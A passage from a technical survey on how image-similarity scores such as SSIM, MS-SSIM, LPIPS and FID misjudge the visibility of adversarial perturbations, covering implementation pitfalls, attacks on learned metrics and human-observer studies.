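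It makes sense to count noise less on a textured patch because texture hides noise from the eye, an effect vision scientists call masking. No pixel norm can represent this effect. The luminance term has a similar justification in Weber's law, which holds that the smallest brightness change people can notice is roughly proportional to the starting brightness. Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity*, show that the luminance term depends almost entirely on the relative change, because C1 is usually tiny compared with μx². Brightening a patch by 10% lowers the term by about 0.005 whether the patch's level is 50 or 200.

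Nilsson and Akenine-Möller object that Weber's law and texture masking both concern something seen against its background within one image, whereas SSIM applies them to the difference between two images. The objection seems stronger for brightness than for noise. A uniformly brightened picture contains no background at the old brightness, so Weber's law hardly applies. But an adversarial perturbation lies on top of the texture in the published picture, and that texture can mask it.

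A more practical weakness is that texture and an edge can have the same standard deviation. A window that is half wall at level 90 and half sky at level 170 has a standard deviation of 40. Noise of ±8 in it scores 0.98, as on the textured patch, even though the wall and sky have no texture to hide the noise. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller found this pattern in computer-rendered scenes with visible grain. SSIM was very high in a wide band around high-contrast edges, although the grain was equally strong on both sides of them.

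SSIM was also designed for a different purpose from the one it serves in research on defences. Wang and colleagues wanted to predict image quality, and they point out that people may see a distortion clearly without minding it. Their contrast-stretched boat image scores 0.92 although it visibly differs from the original. They consider the high score correct because a simple adjustment would recover nearly all of the picture, but the same score would be misleading to someone who wants to know whether a perturbation is invisible. The section on experiments with human observers covers how well SSIM tracks what people notice.

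### Dark regions and colour

The luminance term is too sensitive to differences near black. An all-black image (level 0) against one at level 2 scores 6.5 / (4 + 6.5) = 0.62, while white against level 253, also a difference of two levels, scores 0.99997. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller report that viewers would struggle to see either difference. Black against level 26 already scores about 0.01, so comparisons of black with the remaining 90% of the brightness scale all score between about 0.01 and 0. White against a light grey of level 200 scores 0.97, although that difference is obvious.

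An ordinary 8/255 budget is large enough for SSIM to exaggerate changes in dark regions. Adding 8 levels to every pixel gives an SSIM of 0.998 on a mid-grey image and 0.09 on a black one, so a portrait with a black background can lose far more than one with a grey background. In one of Nilsson and Akenine-Möller's examples, a moon photograph has nearly invisible dark text added to its black sky and the brightness of the moon's surface changed. SSIM rates the text as the larger error. In another, noise covers the whole image evenly, and SSIM rates the dark regions as the most dissimilar, although they thought the noise was hardest to see there. They judged visibility themselves on a calibrated monitor, without a panel of viewers, but readers can check most of their observations by looking at the images.

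SSIM can also miss changes in colour. Its standard definition covers only brightness, and its authors' code takes a greyscale image. *The SSIM Index for Image Quality Assessment*, the web page that distributes the code, describes converting colour pictures to grey before scoring them. Many different colours have the same grey value, so a visible change of colour can disappear at this step. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller lowered one colour channel at a time until SSIM fell to about 0.99, and the differences were still plain to see. In a photograph of a house, the score hardly responded to altered patches on a red door and a red shutter because their grey values had not changed.

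The previous section's colour shift, +8 levels in red and blue and −8 in green, barely changes the grey value. When it is applied to a flat patch in a chessboard pattern, with the signs reversed at every other pixel, SSIM is 0.97 if the software converts the image to grey first, but 0.48 if it scores red, green and blue separately and takes the average. The argument in *Anti-I2V* that SSIM penalises colour shifts unfairly therefore fits per-channel SSIM much better than SSIM on a grey copy.

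Some versions of SSIM handle colour better, but their accuracy can depend heavily on the colour space. Venkataramanan and colleagues tested several on TID2013, a database of 3,000 distorted pictures with human quality ratings. Greyscale SSIM had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the ratings, where 1 would mean the same order. A version that treats the three colour values of a pixel as one mathematical object reached 0.76 in a colour space common in video, but only 0.30 in Lab, the space *Anti-I2V* uses.

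### One name, many programs

Venkataramanan and colleagues wrote their guide because public programs described as computing SSIM implement it differently. They call the result a "bendable ruler". The table lists some of these differences, along with each program's rank correlation with human ratings on TID2013 and on LIVE VQA, a set of 150 distorted videos.

| Program | Window | Shrinks the image first | At the borders | TID2013 | LIVE VQA |
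|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| libvmaf | 11 × 11, Gaussian | yes | uses inner windows only | 0.755 | 0.695 |
| scikit-video | Gaussian | yes | pads with zeros | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| FFmpeg | 8 × 8, equal weights | no | uses inner windows only | 0.658 | 0.599 |
| scikit-image | 11 × 11, Gaussian | no | mirrors the image | 0.628 | 0.549 |
| TensorFlow | Gaussian | no | uses inner windows only | 0.628 | 0.549 |
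| HDRTools | 8 × 8, equal weights | no | uses inner windows only | 0.605 | 0.452 |

One commercial program, ClearView, did even worse on the videos, at 0.376. Changing a single option can also affect the score, as when switching scikit-image from Gaussian to equal weights raises its score on the videos from 0.549 to 0.668.

These figures measure how well each program orders images by quality, not how far apart two programs' scores for the same image would be. Venkataramanan and colleagues describe those gaps as usually slight. Scores can differ more on fine noise, however, because the programs differ in how they shrink images before computing SSIM (see the column on shrinking). Venkataramanan and colleagues also use shrinking to explain why the two best programs did well. On the page with their code, SSIM's developers recommend dividing the image height in pixels by 256, rounding to the nearest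 whole number F (at least 1), averaging the image over blocks of F by F pixels, and only then computing SSIM. This is meant to approximate what someone sees from a distance of three to five image heights.

Averaging F² independent pixels divides the variance of the noise by F². The ±8 noise on a flat patch, which scores 0.48 at full size, therefore scores 0.79 in a picture 512 pixels high and 0.94 in one 1,024 pixels high. The regular chessboard of +8 and −8 cancels out in each block and scores 1. Perturbation papers often use images of these sizes, so readers can't interpret a score without knowing whether the software shrank the image. Zhang's *Evaluation of SSIM* names skipping this step as one reason researchers have reported different SSIM results on the same dataset. The step isn't right for every purpose, though, since someone who zooms in on a portrait will see grain that the averaging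 has removed.

Border handling seems to matter little for large pictures, since scikit-image and TensorFlow treat borders differently but have the same correlations in the table. But a CIFAR-10 picture has room for only 22 by 22 complete windows. Programs that use only complete windows never centre one in the five-pixel border, which makes up more than half of the picture, so an attack that concentrates its changes there would get a better score than it should.

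Even a program with suitable defaults may need extra settings to reproduce the original definition of SSIM. In scikit-image, for example, users have to switch on Gaussian weights and switch off a correction to the covariance (Baker, Pinard and Hammerling, 2022, *On a structural similarity index approach for floating-point data*).

### The wrong data range

The L in the constants has to match the scale of the pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 but L is left at 255, C1 and C2 are still 6.5 and 58.5, while means cannot exceed 1 or variances 0.25. The constants then dominate the formula. Noise equivalent to ±8 levels on a flat patch scores 0.99998 instead of 0.48, and stronger noise scores nearly as high. An all-black image compared with an all-white one, the worst possible pair, still scores 0.87.

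When SSIM is computed with the correct pixel range, noise that moves every pixel by 8 levels can't score above 0.998, even in a window that is half black and half white. A higher average for such noise suggests that the range was set incorrectly.

The opposite mistake, scoring values from 0 to 255 with L at 1, makes the constants negligible. The textured patch still scores 0.98, but the flat one falls to almost zero, so smooth pictures score much lower than they should. Software defaults make both mistakes possible. ITK's *StructuralSimilarityImageFilter* assumes a range based on the number type, 255 for 8-bit integers and 1 for floating-point values, so a floating-point image with values up to 255 gets the wrong constants unless the user sets the range. The function in Lightning AI's *Structural Similarity Index Measure (SSIM)* has no fixed default range.

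When images are scaled from −1 to 1, zero stands for mid-grey, so the over-sensitivity near black moves to mid-grey. A uniform shift of 8 levels on mid-grey then scores 0.09, even with L correctly set to 2. The luminance term can also turn negative if the two means have opposite signs, as Baker and colleagues point out. Converting the images back to a scale that starts at zero before scoring avoids both problems.

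The constants matter even when the range is right. Wang and colleagues found SSIM fairly insensitive to them in their experiments, but Baker and colleagues found an exception in climate-model maps. They compared a rainfall map before and after compression that they thought viewers were unlikely to notice. SSIM was 0.992 with the standard constants, 0.961 with the 0.03 in C2 reduced to 0.01, and 0.754 with it reduced almost to zero. The same changes lowered a temperature map's score by less than 0.01. Such differences arise because C2 matters only where local variance is small, and in flat windows it largely determines the score. On the flat patch with noise of ±8, reducing 0.03 to 0.01 lowers the score from 0.48 to 0.09.

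### Several scales at once

How fine a detail people can see depends on the display and on how far away they sit, so no single scale suits every viewer. Wang, Simoncelli and Bovik, in *Multi-Scale Structural Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2003), therefore compute the contrast and structure terms at five scales. Scale 1 is the full image, and for each further scale they blur the image and halve its width and height. They use the luminance term only at the coarsest scale, and combine everything as a weighted product:

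MS-SSIM = l₅^0.1333 × (c₁s₁)^0.0448 × (c₂s₂)^0.2856 × (c₃s₃)^0.3001 × (c₄s₄)^0.2363 × (c₅s₅)^0.1333

The exponents come from a small experiment. The researchers took ten pictures, each 64 pixels square, and made 60 distorted versions of each, one for every combination of five scales and 12 levels of squared error. Eight people, including one of the researchers, then picked one version from each scale so that all five seemed equal in quality. The middle scales mattered most and the finest least. Choices varied less between people judging the same picture than between pictures judged by the same person, which suggests that the best exponents depend on the picture. The researchers call the method "still rather crude".

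The low weight on the finest scale greatly raises the MS-SSIM score of adversarial noise. If each step averages blocks of two by two pixels, the variance of ±8 noise falls from 64 at scale 1 to 0.25 at scale 5. On a flat patch, the five combined contrast and structure terms are then 0.48, 0.79, 0.94, 0.98 and 0.996, and their weighted product is 0.88. Ordinary SSIM at full size gives 0.48 for the same pair. A paper that reports MS-SSIM will therefore seem to use a much less visible perturbation than one that reports SSIM, even if the perturbations are identical. A smooth perturbation gains less because downsampling removes less of it.

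MS-SSIM can also fail numerically because it raises structure terms to fractional powers such as 0.2856. These terms can be negative, and a negative number raised to such a power has no real value. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller note that many programming languages then return "not a number". They also show that negative terms don't require an unusual image. When they added a chessboard of ±6 levels to one copy of a photograph and the reversed chessboard to another, many windows scored below zero, although they judged the change to have little or no visual impact. MS-SSIM implementations also differ. The code in IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.ssim_arch* scores only the brightness channel by default and leaves out the initial shrinking that SSIM's creators recommend.

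Venkataramanan and colleagues end their guide with recommended settings for single-scale SSIM, a version they call Enhanced SSIM. It uses only brightness, shrinks the image according to the viewing distance (by default three times the screen height), and computes scores in equally weighted 11 by 11 windows placed five pixels apart. Instead of averaging the window scores, it divides their standard deviation by their mean, because they argue that uneven quality predicts poor ratings. Enhanced SSIM raised the rank correlation with human ratings from libvmaf's 0.695 to 0.776 on LIVE VQA, but only from 0.756 to 0.762 on TID2013, where libvmaf was the best ordinary program.

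The new pooling rule suits compressed video, the guide's main subject, better than it suits perturbations. Identical images now score 0 instead of 1, and lower is better, so the values cannot be compared directly with ordinary SSIM. The rule also measures only how uneven the damage is. If a plain grey image is covered by a uniform ±8 chessboard and scored at full size, every window has an SSIM of 0.48, so the standard deviation is zero and the perturbed image gets the same perfect score as an untouched copy.

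## Learned similarity scores and attacks that fool them

LPIPS compares how a trained neural network responds to two images, whereas SSIM uses a hand-written formula. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced LPIPS in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, after finding that the internal features of image classifiers predict human similarity judgements better than PSNR or SSIM. But attackers can fool a similarity measure built on a neural network much as they fool a classifier.

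### How LPIPS works

A classifier such as AlexNet or VGG processes a picture in layers. Each layer produces a grid with a list of numbers at every position. The numbers belong to channels, each of which responds to a particular kind of pattern. LPIPS turns these lists into a distance in four steps:

1. Run both images through the network and keep the outputs of several layers (five for AlexNet and VGG).
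2. At each position, divide the list of channel values by its Euclidean length.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each channel's difference by a fixed weight, square the results and add them up.
4. Average over the positions in each layer, then add the layers together.

The formula is LPIPS(x, y) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σ ‖wₗ ⊙ (x̂ₗ − ŷₗ)‖². The inner sum runs over the Hₗ by Wₗ positions in layer l. At each position, x̂ₗ and ŷₗ are the normalised lists of channel values for x and y, and ⊙ multiplies their difference by the weights wₗ channel by channel.

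After the second step, only the proportions between channels matter. If a perturbation changes two channel values from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the normalised lists are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and their squared differences add up to 0.08 before weighting. A change from (0.03, 0.04) to (0.04, 0.03) also gives 0.08, though it is a hundred times smaller. A faint perturbation where the network responds weakly can therefore add as much to LPIPS as a strong one elsewhere. This may be one reason why Eddoubi and colleagues found that LPIPS values varied so much between pictures under the same budget.

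Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to human judgements on about 151,000 image patches, each 64 pixels square. Online workers saw a patch with two distorted versions and picked the one closer to the original, taking about three seconds per choice. The distortions included noise, blur, small shifts, compression and the typical flaws of image-processing networks, but no adversarial perturbations. A small additional network predicted each choice from the two LPIPS distances, and the researchers adjusted the weights to improve its predictions. They left the classifier unchanged and set any negative weight to zero, so that a larger difference in a channel could never reduce the distance between two images. About half of AlexNet's 1,152 weights ended up at zero, including 80% of those in the first layer.

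On six test sets, LPIPS with AlexNet agreed with 69.8% of human choices, compared with 63.2% for L2 distance and 63.1% for SSIM. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. AlexNet's features already reached 68.9% with equal weights, so most of the improvement came from the classifier rather than from training on human judgements. Retraining all of AlexNet on the judgements improved agreement on the kinds of distortion in the training data, but reduced it from 65.3% to 64.3% on the output of real image-processing programs. This is a reason for caution with adversarial perturbations, which are also unlike the training data.

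The choice of network changes the score because AlexNet and VGG have different channels and fitted weights. The scores also have no absolute scale, because the workers only said which of two patches was closer. An LPIPS of 0.1 therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed level of visibility, and an AlexNet score from one paper can't be compared with a VGG score from another, even for the same image. Papers use both versions. For example, *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) uses VGG throughout, while the 2026 paper with nine scores discussed below uses AlexNet.

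### Texture, colour, naturalness and whole sets

DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity) also compares network features. According to *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023), it computes global measures of the features instead of position-by-position differences, which makes it tolerant of small shifts. However, these global measures contain little information about where a detail belongs. A purifier that replaces a lawn with similar grass could score well on DISTS even though it restored none of the original blades.

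CIEDE2000 measures the colour difference between two pixels, using a colour space designed to match human vision. It treats each pixel separately, so it ignores patterns. On a mid-grey image, adding 8 to every pixel in one half and subtracting 8 from every pixel in the other gives the same total difference as alternating +8 and −8 in a chessboard pattern.

Papers also summarise pixel differences in different ways. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (Ye, Chen and Wang, 2025) reports the Euclidean length of all the per-pixel differences, which ranges from 863 to 4,410 for protected portraits. The images are 512 pixels square, so dividing by 512 gives the root-mean-square difference per pixel, which ranges from 1.7 to 8.6. Comparing the unscaled figures with another paper's per-pixel averages would make the colour changes look hundreds of times larger than they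 are.

The no-reference scores BRISQUE and NIQE measure how far an image's pixel statistics depart from those of natural photographs. Lower scores mean better quality. Neither measures whether the picture still shows the right person, or even the right subject. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on protected portraits and treated a high BRISQUE score as a sign that the protection had spoiled the output. Outputs from unprotected portraits scored 9.8, but three of the eight protections gave lower scores, including −3.2 for FSGM. These outputs were therefore better than the unprotected ones by BRISQUE, yet for FSGM the score on LIQE, a learned no-reference measure on which higher is better, fell from 2.92 to 1.03. On paintings, five of the eight protections improved the BRISQUE score.

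FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of images. It runs every image through Inception, another classifier, and summarises each set's features by their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Since FID uses only the mean and covariance of each set's features, it ignores which output belongs to which input. If a faulty purifier returned the original portraits but matched every one to the wrong input, FID would be zero. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* that the score also depends on preprocessing and sample size. They use 2,048 features and 1,000 images per set, but 1,000 images can vary in at most 999 independent directions, so most of the covariance matrix is poorly estimated.

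### Reversing a metric's judgement

Ghildyal and Liu tested whether small perturbations could change which of two images a metric ranks as closer to an original. They took 12,227 examples from Zhang and colleagues' data in which all five people had chosen the same version. They then perturbed the version the metric ranked as closer until the ranking flipped or the attack ran out of steps. PGD could change each pixel value by at most 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is about 3.8 levels out of 255 and less than half of the common 8/255 budget. Another attack changed a single pixel by any amount.

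They also tested transfer attacks, in which the attacker has no access to the target metric. They perturbed images to fool LPIPS with AlexNet, first shifting pixels slightly and then running ten steps of PGD, and tested the perturbed images on other metrics. The three right-hand columns count only examples on which the metric agreed with people before the attack.

| Metric | Agreed with people | Reversed by PGD | Reversed by one pixel | Reversed by transfer |
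|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 24% | 43% | 9% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% | 16% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% | 21% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 92.4% | 78% | 82% | source of the attack |
| LPIPS, VGG | 89.8% | 88% | 66% | 28% |

LPIPS agrees with people more often than L2 or SSIM does on ordinary distortions, but PGD attacks reverse its judgements much more often than theirs. DISTS resists PGD best, but it still fails on two thirds of the examples when an attack changes one pixel. Ghildyal and Liu call the perturbations imperceptible, but they checked this by eye, not in an experiment with viewers. The perturbations are small, with an average PSNR of 46.8 dB for PGD against AlexNet LPIPS.

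The percentages also depend on how different the two versions were before the attack, since a ranking is easier to reverse when the two scores are close. On 256-pixel images from another dataset, PGD reversed the DISTS ranking in 3.7% of cases and the AlexNet LPIPS ranking in 73%. On images of the same size from a compression challenge, where Ghildyal and Liu think the two versions were harder to tell apart, the rates were 87% and 100%. DISTS was reversed less often than LPIPS both times, but neither of its rates measures its general robustness.

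Researchers have tried to make LPIPS harder to fool. E-LPIPS averages the distance over many random transformations of both images, and ST-LPIPS changes the network so that small shifts affect the score less. The transferred attack reversed only 8% of judgements for ST-LPIPS with AlexNet. But when Ghildyal and Liu ran PGD directly against ST-LPIPS, using 64-pixel images from the second dataset, they reversed 82%, almost as many as for ordinary LPIPS (85%). E-LPIPS was about as vulnerable as VGG LPIPS to the combined transferred attack (26% versus 28% of judgements reversed) and more vulnerable when the attack only shifted pixels (21% versus 6%). Dai and colleagues cite R-LPIPS, a version designed to resist adversarial attacks, as further evidence against relying on a single score, but they use ordinary LPIPS for their own results.

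No-reference scores have the same problem. In *Guardians of Image Quality*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2024) used 14 methods to attack seven such scores, all based on neural networks. On average, the attacks moved a score by 60% of its range and reduced its rank correlation with human quality ratings from 0.75 to 0.45. Mirroring the image before scoring it restored the correlation to 0.71, but an adaptive attack that took the mirroring into account reduced it to 0.36. Of the purifiers tested against adaptive attacks, a version of JPEG compression did best, keeping the correlation at 0.65. None of the 25 defences they tested worked in every setting. They did not attack BRISQUE or NIQE.

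### When fooling a classifier raises the distance

Most people who publish adversarial examples attack a classifier or a generator and use LPIPS only to report how much the image has changed. The attack could still distort the score by accident, because a perturbation that disrupts one network's features may also disrupt the features LPIPS uses. The score would then overstate how much the image has visibly changed.

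Bezirganyan (2023), in an article for appliedAI, tested this with a control. He attacked a VGG classifier, then added each perturbation to pictures other than the one it was made for. These "fake adversaries" contained the same kind of noise, but the classifier got only 7% of them wrong, compared with 99% of the real adversarial examples. If LPIPS measured only visible change, the two groups should have had similar LPIPS scores.

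When LPIPS used VGG as its network, the real adversarial examples had clearly higher scores than the fakes. The Wasserstein distance between the two score distributions was 0.181, compared with only 0.005 when LPIPS used AlexNet. For this L-infinity attack, the bias largely disappeared when LPIPS used a different network from the one under attack.

The error remained for attacks limited by the Wasserstein distance between images instead of a pixel norm. These attacks changed the scores with AlexNet as well, and Bezirganyan concluded that LPIPS isn't a fair way to compare Wasserstein attacks with other kinds. The direction of the error also varied. With a very small budget, one of these attacks produced lower scores than its fakes, but with a larger budget most of its scores were higher.

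This second result is harder to interpret. A Wasserstein perturbation may follow the edges of its own picture and look out of place on another, so the fakes may not match the real examples in visibility. Bezirganyan also looked at the images and found very noticeable changes in those with high LPIPS, while those with low LPIPS were almost indistinguishable from the originals. So some of the difference in scores probably reflected a real difference in visibility. LPIPS tracks visibility in at least one study with viewers, described in the section on experiments with human observers.

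Dai and colleagues' results suggest that FID has a similar bias. They ran seven attacks at a budget of 16/255 and measured how often each fooled a group of eight classifiers, including the one used to compute the attack. The LF column compares only the low-frequency content of the two images. Lower is better for LF, LPIPS, NIQE and FID.

| Attack | Success rate | PSNR | MS-SSIM | LF | LPIPS | NIQE | FID |
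|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0% | 28.61 | 0.953 | 0.0164 | 0.155 | 8.29 | 40.9 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.9% | 26.92 | 0.923 | 0.0228 | 0.289 | 13.08 | 59.9 |
| MDCSMI | 46.7% | 25.57 | 0.903 | 0.0266 | 0.343 | 23.74 | 73.3 |
| DIM | 57.1% | 26.89 | 0.912 | 0.0263 | 0.296 | 10.34 | 76.4 |
| GRA | 74.7% | 26.62 | 0.902 | 0.0283 | 0.262 | 7.88 | 97.5 |
| MDCSMEF | 81.2% | 28.10 | 0.933 | 0.0222 | 0.214 | 7.08 | 112.3 |
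| OPS | 96.1% | 26.18 | 0.879 | 0.0337 | 0.293 | 6.75 | 143.2 |

In this table, the more successful an attack is, the worse its FID. Greater visible damage doesn't explain this pattern well, because MDCSMEF has the second-worst FID but the second-best PSNR, MS-SSIM and LPIPS. FID is computed with Inception, a classifier, and one version of Inception is among the eight classifiers that the attacks were meant to fool. FID here may therefore largely measure how well an attack disrupts classifiers, which makes a successful attack look more conspicuous than it is.

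Bezirganyan's control would also work for protective perturbations. Researchers could add each portrait's perturbation to someone else's portrait and see whether the LPIPS score falls. If it did, and viewers found the perturbation equally noticeable in both portraits, the drop would show how much of the original score came from the perturbation's effect on network features.

### When a method optimises the score

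The opposite bias arises if a method uses the score while it runs. Ghildyal and Liu also perturbed the version that LPIPS ranked as further from the original, and in 60% of cases this made LPIPS rank it as closer. The perturbation only added distortion, so the better score did not reflect a better image. Any method that searches for a low LPIPS score can find such improvements, even if its designers didn't intend it. Glaze, a tool that protects artists' styles, uses LPIPS to limit its perturbation, so its score partly reflects the limit its designers chose.

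Restored images can benefit in the same way. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* notes that LPIPS with VGG generalises the "perceptual loss" that many restoration networks minimise during training. A purifier trained with that loss therefore has an advantage on VGG LPIPS over one trained on squared error. Scoring with AlexNet should reduce the advantage but may not remove it, because perturbations made for one version of LPIPS often affect the other.

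Gushchin and colleagues give the example of the video encoder libaom, which has an option that sharpens the picture to raise its score on VMAF, a widely used quality metric. They also cite evidence that training an image-enlarging network to improve a no-reference score can create visible artefacts.

Tuning can introduce this bias even when the algorithm never computes the score. Dai and colleagues propose ST, an addition to existing attacks meant to reduce how many pixels they change by the full budget. One setting controls its strength. They chose its value separately for each attack, from 0.25 for PGD to 3.9 for OPS, based on which gave the best imperceptibility scores on the same 1,000 images they used for the final results. The original attacks had no such setting, so some of ST's advantage may come from this selection. Tuning on a separate set of images would have avoided this problem.

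### Nine scores, fewer than nine votes

Every score has weaknesses, so papers often report many of them. Dai and colleagues use nine: PSNR, MS-SSIM, LPIPS, DISTS, LF, NIQE, FID and two more learned scores, TOPIQ-FR and CLIP-IQA. ST improved all nine for six of the seven attacks, and all but FID for PGD, for a total of 62 improvements in 63 comparisons.

However, the comparisons are not independent. ST raised PSNR for every attack, by 0.5 to 2.6 dB, and a perturbation with less squared error will usually score better on other full-reference measures too. Some of the nine scores also overlap heavily. In the table above, MS-SSIM and LF rank the seven attacks in the same order, which is unsurprising because MS-SSIM gives little weight to the finest details and LF ignores them.

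Adding more similarity scores to an average helps less when their errors are correlated. Suppose each of n scores equals the true visibility plus an error, the errors are equally large, and every pair of errors has correlation r. Averaging the scores then reduces the error as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent scores would. Nine scores are therefore equivalent to 1.8 independent scores when r is 0.5, and to about 1.2 when r is 0.8.

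Two similarity scores will agree if both accurately follow what people see, but they may also agree because they share a flaw, such as relying on features that the attack disrupts. To tell these cases apart, researchers need human ratings, so that they can measure each score's errors and check whether those errors are correlated.

Taking a majority vote among the scores can also hide a useful disagreement. OPS has the best NIQE of the seven original attacks but the worst result on five other scores, including MS-SSIM, DISTS and FID, so NIQE would be outvoted. But NIQE measures whether an image looks like a natural photograph, and someone who never sees the original might care more about that than about fidelity to it.

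The choice of similarity scores can decide which defence is best on the most scores. In Ye and colleagues' comparison of portrait protections at a budget of 16/255, FSGM is best on PSNR, SSIM and CIEDE2000, while SimAC is best on LPIPS. If the researchers had replaced SSIM and CIEDE2000 with two more distances based on network features, SimAC might well have been best on most of the scores instead.

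## Experiments with human observers

Several research groups have tested whether people can see perturbations. The results vary widely even for the same perturbation budget, partly because the tasks differed. Some participants named the object in a picture, and some said when a photograph began to look different. Others compared two versions of a photograph or judged a single one.

### Close in a norm but different to the eye

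Researchers who use a norm limit as a proxy for similarity assume that images within the limit look alike, and that images that look alike fall within the limit. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that closeness in the norm is neither sufficient nor necessary for similarity.

The slight rotations and shifts that Borji describes show that two pictures can look alike even when the Lp distance between them is large. Sharif and colleagues give two examples from earlier work, a dog and a horse in pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Each transformed picture still looks much like its original, but at least 3,010 of its 3,072 values differ, the L2 distance is at least 15.8, and the largest change is at least 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both L2 distances are more than 30 times a limit of 0.5. SSIM also does badly,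 with a score of only 0.36 for the two horse pictures.

To test whether closeness is enough to make two images look alike, the researchers recruited 399 people online, divided them into separate groups, and asked each person to label 25 small images using ten categories. One group saw original images and a second saw ordinary adversarial examples. A third saw images about as far from the originals as those examples, but designed to mislead people as well as the classifier. If two groups label two versions of a picture differently, the versions can't look alike. The table shows the share of correct labels.

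| Distance from the original | Participants | Originals | Ordinary adversarial examples | Designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4% to 5% of pixels | 201 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 | 99 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity of 0.1 | 99 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the L0 experiment, one member of the team edited images of handwritten digits by hand, changing an average of about 35 of the 784 pixels, until the classifier labelled each image as a different digit. People then read the wrong digit almost every time, and were nearly as confident (4.19 on a five-point scale) as those who saw the originals (4.47). For the other two norms, the researchers used an algorithm to alter CIFAR-10 photographs. It kept the norm within the same limit for both kinds of altered image, but raised SSIM for the second group and lowered it for the third. At an L2 distance of 6, this difference in SSIM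 alone changed how often people recognised the object by 32 percentage points.

The L2 and L-infinity budgets are large by current standards. An L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the 0.5 that Tran and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, and gives a PSNR of only 19.3 dB. An L-infinity distance of 0.1 is 25.5/255, about three times the common 8/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that it might be impossible to fool people within tighter limits. They also stress that their results don't mean published attacks are visible. A limit may permit a misleading image that a particular attack would never produce.

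Labelling is a coarse test of similarity. It reveals a difference between two versions of an image only when people label them differently, and people can recognise a horse through a good deal of noise. The 89% in the second row therefore supports the claim that the object remains recognisable at an L2 distance of 6, which is much weaker than the claim that the change is invisible. Sharif and colleagues nevertheless take it as support for 6 as a reasonable L2 bound.

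They also found that SSIM can be higher for an image whose content has changed than for one with added noise. Swapping the faces of Judi Dench and Daniel Craig in a photograph gave an SSIM of 0.95 with the original, while adding uniform noise gave 0.87.

### The just-noticeable difference

The just-noticeable difference is the smallest change a person can detect. Psychologists can measure it by strengthening a change until the person reports seeing it. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, used this method to test norms without first choosing a budget. They did so because researchers relied on norms so widely. Of 32 papers they surveyed, 27 used pixel norms in attacks. A fifth of those assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, half used them because earlier papers had, and the rest gave no justification.

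The researchers used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels, and prepared ten patterns of change for each. Two came from attacks on the classifier Inception V3. The other eight moved a chosen set of pixel values towards mid-grey, all by the same number of levels. Participants strengthened the pattern one step at a time with an arrow key and stopped when the picture first looked different from the original. They could step back to the original at any point. Four hidden checks used a picture that suddenly became very noisy at step 20. The researchers kept only the 42 of 68 participants who stopped within two steps of that point every time.

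Suppose people notice a change exactly when its Lp norm reaches some threshold, which may differ between photographs. Then all just-noticeable changes to one photograph must have the same norm. A pattern that changes s values by a levels each has a norm of a × s^(1/p). So if two patterns change the same number of values, people should notice them at the same a, whatever p is. If they notice them at different values of a on even one photograph, the assumption is false for every positive p.

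In the cat picture, people needed a median change of 62 levels to notice 288 scattered red values, but only 37 when the values lay around the eyes. In the panda picture, they needed 57.5 levels for 288 scattered red values, but 31 when the 288 values were all three colours of 96 scattered pixels. Every Lp norm also implies that people should notice a uniform change at a lower level when it covers more values. In the panda picture, however, they noticed a change to a central square at 6 levels and a change to the whole picture only at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's border stood out against the black-and-white animal.

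These figures for the panda can be turned into norms. If one of the norms matched perception, the four numbers in its column would be equal. L3, the 3-norm, is the cube root of the sum of the cubed changes.

| Just-noticeable change to the panda | Values changed | L1 | L2 | L3 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered red values | 288 | 16,560 | 976 | 380 | 57.5 |
| Scattered pixels, all colours | 288 | 8,928 | 526 | 205 | 31 |
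| Central square | 30,603 | 183,618 | 1,050 | 188 | 6 |
| Whole picture | 268,203 | 2,547,929 | 4,920 | 613 | 9.5 |

The largest L1 distance is 285 times the smallest. The ratio is a little over 9 for both L2 and L-infinity, and 3.3 for the 3-norm. Sen and colleagues likewise found that the 3-norm varied least across all their data, after they put the measures on one scale by dividing each by its value between the photograph and a black image. L1 gives too much weight to the number of changed values and L-infinity gives it none, so it makes sense that a norm in between fits better. However, a threefold spread is still large for a measure that is supposed to be constant.

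People were much more sensitive to adversarial noise than to these smooth shifts. The median participant noticed the one-step attack on the panda at an L1 norm of 1,068,581, or about 4 levels per value. For PGD on the macaw, the median L2 norm was 1,049, a root-mean-square change of about 2 levels, compared with 8.5 levels for the shift of the whole picture. Viewers therefore noticed the noise at about a quarter of the size, a difference in sensitivity that the norm doesn't capture.

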